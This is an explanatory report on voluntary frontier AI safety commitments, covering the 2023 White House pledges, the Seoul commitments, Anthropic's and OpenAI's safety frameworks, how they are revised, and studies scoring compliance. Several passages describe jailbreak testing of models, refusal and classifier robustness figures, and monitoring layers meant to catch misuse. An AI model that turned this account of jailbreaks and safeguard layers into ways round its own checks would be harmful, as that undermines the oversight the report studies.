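# Voluntary frontier AI safety commitments: design, independent review and weakening under competition

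## What frontier AI developers have promised, and in what form

Voluntary frontier AI safety commitments are promises by frontier developers to limit severe risks from their AI systems. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability; Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the best known. The risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and loss of human control over the AI. Developers made the first of these promises in 2023, before California or the European Union had passed a law on these risks.

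A safety framework is a document in which one developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its own models. The developer applies the framework itself and can rewrite it. A joint pledge is a text that several developers sign, usually at a government's invitation, and it has no legal force of its own. Legislatures can also impose legal duties on developers, which a public authority can enforce.

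In practice the forms overlap. The largest joint pledge, signed in Seoul in 2024, is mostly a promise to publish a safety framework, and California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a second document to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice, while keeping its older voluntary framework as the foundation. Some practices in the voluntary framework go beyond what the law requires, so whether a particular OpenAI promise is enforceable depends partly on which document contains it.

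### From the White House to Seoul

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced pledges from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test new models for dangerous abilities before release, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model. They also promised to give outsiders a way to report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, research harms to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. The promises about particular models covered only systems more powerful than any then on the market, and the companies meant the pledges to last until regulation on the same subjects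 took effect. Eight more companies joined that September.

The White House text included no plan for bad test results and set no level of danger at which a company would hold back a model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which did set such a level, first took effect on 19 September 2023, according to the company's version history (Anthropic, 2023). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had introduced the idea of such a policy earlier that year. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

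A few days later, at the AI Seoul Summit, what a few companies were already doing became a joint pledge. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Samsung, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, and four have joined since. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. In the framework, the company was to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate protection, explain how it would keep risks below them, and say what it would do if it could not. In the extreme case, the signatories promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. They also promised to assign responsibility within the company and to explain how outsiders such as governments and academics are involved. Finally, they agreed to report publicly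 on how they carried out the commitments, unless doing so would increase risks or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

Under the Seoul text, each company was to choose its own thresholds, so two signatories could honour it while setting their thresholds at quite different levels of danger. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published frameworks or drafts around the February 2025 deadline. By the end of that year, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

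### The if-then commitment

In the early frameworks, developers promise that if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, they will either have specified safeguards in place or stop work on the model. Safeguards are measures that lower risk, such as security for model weights or filters against misuse.

An if-then commitment is useful because it requires a company to pay for strong safeguards only once tests show that a model is dangerous. A company that had promised in 2023 to guard every model as if it could help build a bioweapon would have spent heavily to protect models that could not. If-then commitments also let people who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive agree on what should happen when one does, and the company decides how it will respond before it has a finished product and customers waiting for it.

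But the scheme depends on tests detecting a dangerous ability in time, and a model can improve a lot between tests. To address this, Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months and a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin meant to give warning well before a larger model gained a dangerous ability. After a year, Anthropic conceded that its techniques could not support confident predictions about when that would happen. It also lengthened the interval to six months, saying that rushing made the tests worse.

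The company also has to know in advance which safeguards would be enough. OpenAI did not know this for its highest level of danger. Instead of listing protections for that level, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises to halt further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls of the necessary standard. On a close reading, the halt ends when OpenAI has written that standard down, although a separate clause still requires sufficient safeguards during development.

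Not every framework includes conditions for stopping work. Of the twelve that METR compared in December 2025, nine had conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight had conditions for halting its development. Anthropic's was among the eight, but the company removed its commitment to pause in February 2026. All twelve frameworks had a provision for updating them.

### What a framework contains

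A typical framework starts by listing the risks it covers. Most of the twelve cover biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and about half cover AI that automates AI research, which could bring about every other danger sooner. Cohere's instead focuses on malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It uses "severe" to mean thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because the risk did not meet these criteria, whereas Google DeepMind's framework includes harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote with the law in mind, also includes harmful manipulation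 among its risk tiers.

Most capability thresholds describe in words what a model could do and for whom. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it gives a novice with only basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar threshold, based on significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Microsoft grades models from low to critical. xAI and Magic, a coding-AI company, rely more on benchmark scores, which are easier for outsiders to check but may miss abilities that the benchmarks don't measure. The wording also varies in strength. OpenAI writes that it does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, while xAI lists thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

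The tests have to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can look harmless but still be able to help anyone who gets past the refusals. Testers therefore try to draw out everything the model can do, a practice known as elicitation. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found provisions for it in seven of the twelve frameworks.

The safeguards that follow are of two main kinds. Eleven frameworks include security for model weights, because a thief who has the weights can remove any protections the developer built in. All twelve include deployment measures, such as filters and limits on who gets access.

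The remaining parts of the frameworks cover who decides, what the company publishes, and how it changes the text. All twelve frameworks include some form of oversight, but the form differs by company. Anthropic issued eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them in the last four months of that period, and it publicly logs each version with a summary of the changes.

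### One model, from test to release

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, sets out what happens once the company has trained a model and plans to sell access to it.

Staff first run automated tests on a variant of M that almost never refuses, using the strongest settings and supporting software available. OpenAI has set a warning score for each test in advance, and M exceeds it in biology. The results go in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can decide whether M has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to get dangerous help from the model. It considers the scores along with how sound the tests were and any other evidence it has. Suppose it orders a laboratory study, and novices working with M get much further towards making a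 known pathogen than they could have with the tools available in 2021. The group then finds that M is High in biology.

OpenAI may keep developing M under tight security but may not yet release it. Staff list the ways M could lead to severe harm, match each with a safeguard, and choose a method and a pass mark for measuring how well the safeguard works. For malicious users, they might show that M's refusals withstand jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round them), that monitoring catches abusers before they achieve much, or that only trusted people have access. They record all this in a Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the remaining risk. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the protection insufficient and proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited release. In deciding, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already create.

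The group can only make recommendations. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. When M goes on sale, OpenAI publishes the scope and results of its tests, its reasons for release and the safeguards in place, though it may redact or summarise any of this to protect safety or intellectual property. Everyone with a vote in this process works for OpenAI or sits on its board. Outside experts may test the model or give an opinion if OpenAI decides the case calls for it.

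If M had been rated "Critical", the level above High, the halt on development would also have applied. OpenAI applied that part of the framework to a real model, Astra, in 2026. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. It had settled the question by 1 September. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack that took control of the host machine. OpenAI concluded in the same post that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release.

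Some of the evidence for that finding is public. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past the model's refusals, and OpenAI relied on further layers, including classifiers and monitoring, to stop those. OpenAI itself judged whether the layers together "sufficiently minimize" the risk, as its framework puts it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model on 3 September, after announcing that only a small group of testers would at first be able to use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

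### The joint pledges of autumn 2026

A new White House accord came that same month and is relevant here mainly for its provisions on outside review. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed by governments and companies, followed in November.

The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December, are the most recent and the loosest. King Charles had brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that hosts policy discussions, then ran the confidential talks that produced the ten principles. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) summarises them as calling for AI that serves people and the environment, a fair sharing of its benefits and burdens, and "prudence at the frontier". The principles also call for humans to keep responsibility for the most consequential decisions,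 according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). The foundation adds that the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

It is unclear whether any company signed, which would be a stronger promise than taking part in the discussion. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft "signatories". The Ditchley Foundation mentions only "participants" from those companies and Amazon who contributed to the work.

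### The frameworks in force

The twelve published frameworks differ in age as well as scope. The table shows them as of December 2025, with later changes for Anthropic and OpenAI. Any of the other ten companies may have revised its framework during 2026.

| Developer | Framework | Risks covered in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.3 (26 May 2026), since followed by 3.4 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; automated AI research; cyber operations |
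| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (15 April 2025), rewrite announced August 2026 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Malicious use; loss of control |
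| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN; cyber operations; advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | CBRN; cyber operations; automated AI research |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Cyber; CBRN; persuasion; large-scale discrimination |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Malicious use; harmful outputs |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Biological; cyber |
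| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Loss of control; misuse |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Cyber; automated AI research; autonomous replication; biological |

OpenAI's entry is the least settled. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" its framework to cover training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the work as a rewrite already in progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still judging Astra by version 2's definition of Critical. OpenAI also wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it announced the rewrite eleven days after first finding that Astra might already have reached it.

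## When a promise that can be revised still binds

A company that writes its own safety framework can also rewrite it, as OpenAI plans to do. How much the framework restrains the company depends partly on the kinds of statements it contains.

A commitment is a statement about the speaker's own future conduct that gives the speaker more to lose by acting differently. A forecast describes what will probably happen, and a company whose forecast fails has made a mistake but has not broken a promise. A goal is a result the company will try to reach but may miss. A recommendation is advice that the person giving it need not follow.

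One row of a table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), on AI that can automate AI research, contains a commitment, a forecast, a recommendation and a goal. Anthropic promises to publish reports on its safety work, expects to lead the industry in reducing risks, and recommends that developers protect model weights to roughly Security Level 4, a standard from the research institute RAND that is meant to stop theft by states. The goal is comprehensive monitoring of its internal AI development. Anthropic writes that it "will" achieve this, which sounds like a commitment, and in a footnote it calls the whole column a summary of commitments. But the monitoring comes from a separate list of goals, which Anthropic describes elsewhere in the policy as "not hard commitments".

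### Four tests of a commitment

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), treated commitment as giving up some of one's own options to change what other people expect. In one example, a buyer wants to convince a seller that he won't pay more than $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller has no reason to believe him. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would then cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him, so the seller can believe he would refuse.

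Ulysses used a similar device to hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any order to release him. This worked because the crew controlled the ropes. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy "binds them to a mast". The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

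The buyer's bet is strong for four reasons, and each gives a test for a company's promise:

- **Specificity.** The bet names a price, so nobody can argue about whether the buyer exceeded it. A company that promises to keep risk "acceptable" can argue about it.
- **Visibility.** The third party will find out what the buyer paid. Outsiders often can't see inside an AI company.
- **Cost.** The buyer loses $5,000 if he breaks his word.
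- **Control of the text.** The buyer can't cancel the bet on his own.

A promise can be specific and still depend on the company to report its own shortfalls. Anthropic's first policy set a three-month testing interval, which was specific enough that a delay of three days counted as a shortfall. The public learned of the delay only because Anthropic disclosed it in October 2024.

### Anthropic's policy, clause by clause

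Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December.

Procedural clauses do best on the tests. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report, its own assessment of the dangers from its models, every three to six months, and anyone can check whether it does so on time. It also promises that no non-disparagement agreement will stop staff from raising safety concerns, and an employee who was given such an agreement could produce it as evidence of a breach.

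Promises about safeguards are harder to check. Anthropic has committed to maintaining or improving the protections against chemical and biological weapons that it activated in May 2025, which it calls ASL-3. These include classifiers (AI filters that block dangerous requests and answers) at least as robust as its first ones. Outsiders can test the filters by trying to get past them, but they can't inspect the security around the model weights. Anthropic may change the details as long as the protection stays equally strong, and Anthropic itself judges whether it does.

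Under another clause, Anthropic will either keep a safeguard as described in a Risk Report or "track and report noteworthy changes", usually in a later report. It could therefore drop a safeguard and still comply by disclosing the change months later. Anthropic adds only that it "should" make a strong attempt to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk.

The industry-wide recommendations are not commitments under any of the tests, because Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". However, it does promise to act in line with them in some situations that depend on what its competitors do.

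Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, most of them with target dates. The goals are often specific, and Anthropic reports publicly on whether it has met them. But it can change them, and the policy doesn't require a board vote when it does. Anthropic says only that it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it can't meet it.

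No clause sets a penalty for a breach. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promises to investigate, protect them from retaliation and update the board every quarter. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board but only "may" tell the public. For most breaches, then, the consequences for Anthropic depend on whether people outside the company find out and how much they mind.

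### Who can change the text

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects a majority of the board. The LTBT can't veto a revision, although it could in time elect different directors. It has more direct power over outside reviewers, because Anthropic can't appoint them without the LTBT's approval.

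The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy and handles reports of breaches. One person can therefore propose a rule, decide what it means and investigate whether the company followed it. As a safeguard, complaints about the officer's own conduct must also go to at least one board member.

Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect and record what has changed. It can wait until that day to publish, so outsiders may have no chance to object first. Staff had much more warning of version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite that dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by Mowshowitz, says many staff could follow early discussions from January 2025 and that drafts close to the final text circulated widely for at least three months.

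OpenAI's executives decide whether to revise the company's framework, under the terms of its 2025 version. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend changes, which go through the same process as its recommendations on releases. Anthropic's directors must approve a change before it takes effect, which is a somewhat stricter requirement. Google DeepMind's framework also provides for its own revision, as do the others that METR compared.

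Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives anyone outside its own governance a vote on the text of its safety commitments, so either company can loosen them with only internal approval.

### The argument that a revisable promise constrains nothing

Sceptics argue that a promise constrains a company only if it removes an option or makes that option less attractive. They say that a company that can rewrite its promise will do so when keeping it becomes burdensome, and that rewriting does it little harm. They conclude that the promise never stops the company from doing anything it would otherwise have done.

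Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI developers, draws a similar conclusion from their record. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky says that AI companies that promise to do something safe and expensive "renege as soon as the bill comes due", though he can recall one exception.

The premise about options is Schelling's own and is hard to dispute. The premise that a company can rewrite whenever it likes is only partly true. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies and later led the writing of version 3.0 at Anthropic, began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took a year. A company that needs a year can't use a rewrite to escape a problem it faces next week. But nothing in the policy requires such a delay, and a small edit can come at a convenient time. In May 2025, the same month it activated its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic narrowed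 the standard to exclude more kinds of malicious insider.

The weakest premise is that a company loses little by rewriting its commitments. One reason is that Anthropic gives public notice of changes to its policy. It keeps a public log and publishes a copy of most versions with the changes marked. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also has a section on how the policy has changed since the previous report. Anthropic would breach the policy if it weakened a clause quietly, so a reader who checks the log at least knows which promises are still in force, although notice doesn't prevent Anthropic from weakening them.

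Staff may also restrain the company, though they are better placed to enforce the current policy than to stop the company from changing it. Thomas accepts that the policy played some role in recruiting people who worry about AI, and such people might object or leave if the company abandoned it. The company must share each full Risk Report with at least 200 employees, although until July 2026 it had to share it with all staff who had regular clearance. But employees have no vote on revisions, and Thomas and his colleague Sam Bowman both defended version 3.0 in public.

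Concern for its reputation can also hold a company to its promise. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance institute, argue that Anthropic's old pledge to pause made it riskier for the company to release a model without adequate safeguards, because doing so would have drawn public scrutiny and possibly the attention of regulators. They doubt that the reaction would be the same if the company admitted in a Risk Report that the risk was unacceptably high but justified the release. According to Mowshowitz, when Anthropic dropped the pledge, almost all mainstream coverage described it as abandoning or walking back its core safety promises. Anthropic must have expected some criticism but dropped the pledge anyway.

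Some of the best evidence against the sceptics comes from Karnofsky, who wanted the old promise gone. He reports feeling enormous pressure inside Anthropic to conclude that its models had not reached the higher capability thresholds, because crossing one would have required the company to slow down or pause. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. But a promise that constrained nothing would not have created that pressure, so the old policy did have force, though some of it affected the measurements instead of the company's conduct, as intended.

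The sceptics' conclusion is therefore too strong, but a narrower version is true. A promise that a company can revise binds it only while keeping the promise harms the company less than changing it would. A long pause could lose a frontier developer its place among the leaders, which is probably worse than a few weeks of bad headlines. A promise to publish a report is far easier to keep, so it is more likely to last.

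### What the Roadmap's deadlines achieved

Anthropic also replies to the sceptics that a public deadline helps get work done even when there is no penalty for missing it. Many of its safety projects need several departments to cooperate, and publishing a goal shows them all that the company's leaders want it met. Anthropic credits its earlier policy with pushing it to build better classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something like that policy. Both accounts come from inside the company, and nobody can observe what it would have done without the policy.

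The Roadmap provides a more detailed record. The table draws on the log that Anthropic (2026) keeps with its current goals and on the archive of earlier goals in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026).

| Goal | Original target | What had happened by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic later decided against a follow-up goal |
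| Launch ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April |
| First study of a highly isolated research environment | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Prototype for tracing outputs to a particular set of model weights | 30 September 2026 | Built and running on live traffic |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside bounty hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |
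| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |

The jailbreak goal has the clearest result. Anthropic compared an automated system with the outsiders it pays to find ways past its classifiers, using eight questions and three generations of classifier. The system beat the best human answer in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, whereas the bounty programme had taken weeks or months. Anthropic itself judged that it had met the goal, although the original goal covered chemical as well as biological weapons and the reported comparison used only its biological classifiers.

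Anthropic did less well on its goal for Claude's constitution, its statement of how its model should behave. It had planned to update the public text within 90 days of an internal change. In July it moved the start of the 90 days to the deployment of a model trained on the new text, which gives it longer, and called this a clarification. In October it retired the goal, eighteen days after the target date. It admitted that it had challenged its own arguments about the model's alignment less than it had intended. It had also stopped routinely checking its training data against the constitution, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

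Deadlines seem to have helped most when Anthropic already had a technical plan. Anthropic postponed them when other work looked more urgent. Ten days before the isolated-environment study was due, Anthropic moved its staff to broader security improvements, which it said would do more for safety. That may well be right. Outsiders can see that the date moved but don't have the information to judge the reason.

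Some goals are also almost impossible to miss. One is for Anthropic to either publish a proposal on how governments could control the pace of AI development or explain why it has not, by 15 January 2027.

Williams and Freund value the Roadmap because it makes Anthropic's plans easier to assess, but they note that the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggest that the company could promise minimum staffing or spending for those goals, or require board approval to release models above a certain capability. Either promise would be specific, and outsiders could check the spending if Anthropic published the figures.

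### Was the policy ever binding?

Karnofsky argues for flexibility partly because so little is known about future models. A company that writes a rule too early may later have to spend effort on a measure that does little for safety instead of on more useful work. He thinks goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, like the target for resisting jailbreaks. Protecting model weights from state-backed thieves did not meet that standard, because he saw no way to do it within about two years without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much.

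He also argues that people should judge a revision by whether the new policy is better, without presuming that loosening a promise is wrong. The Roadmap carries a weaker threat than a halt to training, and he says it is an open question whether the Roadmap will be effective. He expects much of the motivation to come from embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews.

His critics mostly accept that the old policy was unworkable. Habryka says Anthropic should never have published it and was right to abandon it, but he adds that people who break promises should still answer for them. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to act on it, but objects that people had relied on the promise and that Anthropic had benefited from their trust.

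The record supports that complaint. When the first version of the policy was in force, a critic wrote that it was unclear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and quoted Anthropic's commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind. Hubinger now says he was describing the conditions as they stood and never claimed they could not change. Thomas writes that the early text and many employees' statements made the commitments look much more ironclad than they were, that this showed poor judgement, and that he was among those at fault.

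Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had warned it might relax key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself irrevocably. Williams and Freund likewise find that the company gave this impression and failed to correct it, though both had always thought a pause unlikely.

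Karnofsky is right that the text never bound Anthropic irrevocably. But on Schelling's account, a commitment works by changing what other people expect, and by that standard the critics have the better case. While Anthropic's staff encouraged people to expect a pause, the company gained recruits and an answer to its critics.

The remaining disagreement is about how much to trust future commitments. Mowshowitz sees a pattern, because many people had earlier understood that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and it later did. He now wants the company to say it is "intending" to do things rather than "committed" to them. He accepts that stated aims make good conduct more likely but thinks they have little effect once a company has decided against it. Bowman describes version 3.0 as an attempt to find out which firm commitments have the most leverage. Habryka answers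 that a commitment isn't firm if the company is still experimenting with it.

Williams and Freund are more forgiving. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. Pausing would have meant falling behind, and using the escape clause would have rewarded the company for arguing that its models added little risk. They prefer the third option, provided Anthropic follows through on the new policy.

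Mowshowitz said he would publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. It is too early to tell whether the pause will be long and costly enough to meet his test.

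Even a costly pause would not show that the written policy binds Anthropic, because in version 3.4 the company reserves the right to pause in situations that no clause covers. Its chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. A pause that no clause demanded would be evidence that Anthropic is willing to do so. That would fit Mowshowitz's view, since he puts more hope in a company taking a stand now than in its promise to take one later.

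## Whether developers have kept their promises

Even if a company can rewrite a promise, its conduct can be checked against the wording in force at the time. The company complies if its conduct meets that wording and breaches the promise if it does not. If the company loosens the wording before it acts, it has weakened the promise but not breached it.

An outside reviewer may find that a company kept its promise, that it broke it, or that the public evidence doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI promises in its framework to publish test results when it releases a model, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which contains those results, is dated the day of the release. xAI missed its own deadline of 10 May 2025 for the final version of its framework, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. But outsiders can't tell whether most developers guard their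 model weights as well as they promised, because the evidence is inside the companies. Critics sometimes say such a promise was broken when they have only failed to find evidence that it was kept, and companies sometimes say they kept it without providing evidence.

### Scoring the White House pledges

The most thorough check of a joint pledge is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a study from the 2025 AAAI/ACM conference on AI, Ethics and Society. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House pledges, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They used the wording of the eight pledges to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, they split the pledge to protect model weights into three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which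 staff can access the weights.

Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of the 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Scores also differed widely between pledges.

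| White House pledge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research harms to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models for dangerous abilities | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

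The pledge that ranks last has two averages because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir, which gets no points for weight security in the text but full marks in a table. The pledge ranks last with either average. On individual indicators, all 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which also helps promote the models, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

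### How silence affects the scores

Wang and colleagues gave a company zero on a pledge when they found no relevant documents, as well as when the documents they found fell short of the pledge. Only the pledge on public reporting committed the companies to publish anything about their conduct, so a company that runs a good insider-threat programme but never mentions it publicly gets the same zero as a company that has no programme.

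The researchers acknowledge this but reply that the companies made their pledges in public, partly to earn trust, and should be willing to show what they have done. They add that at least one company met each of the weight-security indicators, so companies can disclose something without helping thieves. That is a good argument for disclosure, but a company that hasn't published evidence may still have kept its pledge.

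Adobe's results show how much this matters. In the full version of *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Adobe has 11 points and 19 zeros. The only explanation for ten of the zeros is that the researchers found no relevant evidence. Three of those ten concern public reporting, where not publishing is itself a failure. The other seven concern areas such as weight security and privacy, on which Adobe had not promised to publish. If Adobe did all seven without saying so, crediting it for them would raise its score from 37% to 60%.

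Other grading rules raised the scores. Half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, yet they received full marks for labelling such output. Leaving out those points would lower the overall average from 53% to 50%. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. For example, Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

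Actual compliance could therefore be higher or lower than the scores, which mostly measure how much evidence each company has published. Asking the companies directly produced a similar pattern, however. According to Wang and colleagues, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä contacted the seven original signatories for *MIT Technology Review* in 2024, and six replied. She found more evidence of progress on testing and watermarking than on information sharing and reporting, so the low scores for the latter two probably aren't due to the scoring method alone.

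### Anthropic's account of its first year

A company can see much more of its own conduct than outsiders can. When Anthropic replaced the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it published a list of ways it had fallen short of that version. The list included a three-day delay in testing, which was the least important of the shortfalls.

Some of Anthropic's tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers or taking the best of several attempts. In one area of risk, Anthropic did not design its tests to establish the promised sixfold safety buffer and relied instead on observation and rough predictions. It also replaced the tasks in its test of model autonomy without updating the policy, although an ambiguous clause may have required an update.

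Anthropic concluded that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. Its admissions are more convincing than that conclusion, because a company has little reason to invent failures but good reason to play them down. The conclusion is also harder to check because the missing techniques were left out of the tests that would show how dangerous the models were. Anthropic did disclose the gaps in its internal report at the time, and thought it unlikely that the tests had seriously underestimated the models.

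The next version of the policy relaxed the rules on the testing interval and the buffer. Anthropic did not excuse the missing elicitation techniques and began tracking such gaps systematically. It said it had learned from the review that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of its compliance.

Tests completed three days after the three-month limit breached the first version, but they would have met the second version's six-month deadline. A company's compliance record can therefore improve without any change in its conduct, so comparisons between years have to account for which version was in force.

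### Missed deadlines and late reports

Missed publication deadlines are the easiest breaches to prove. The Seoul signatories had until the February 2025 summit to publish a safety framework. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page gained signatories up to 7 February 2025, days before the summit, so it is fairest to judge only the original sixteen.

Six of the developers missed the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute as having published no framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with frameworks, and none of the six was among them. Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

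The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test and found that most of the sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, had failed to meet at least one part of the promise. A company could publish on time and still leave out something it had agreed to include. xAI's February 2025 draft consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's monitoring. xAI published a more complete version that August.

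A missing safety report is harder to judge, because neither the White House pledge nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline for publishing one after a release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) contrasts the release with Google's pledges to report on its models' abilities, limits and safety tests. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

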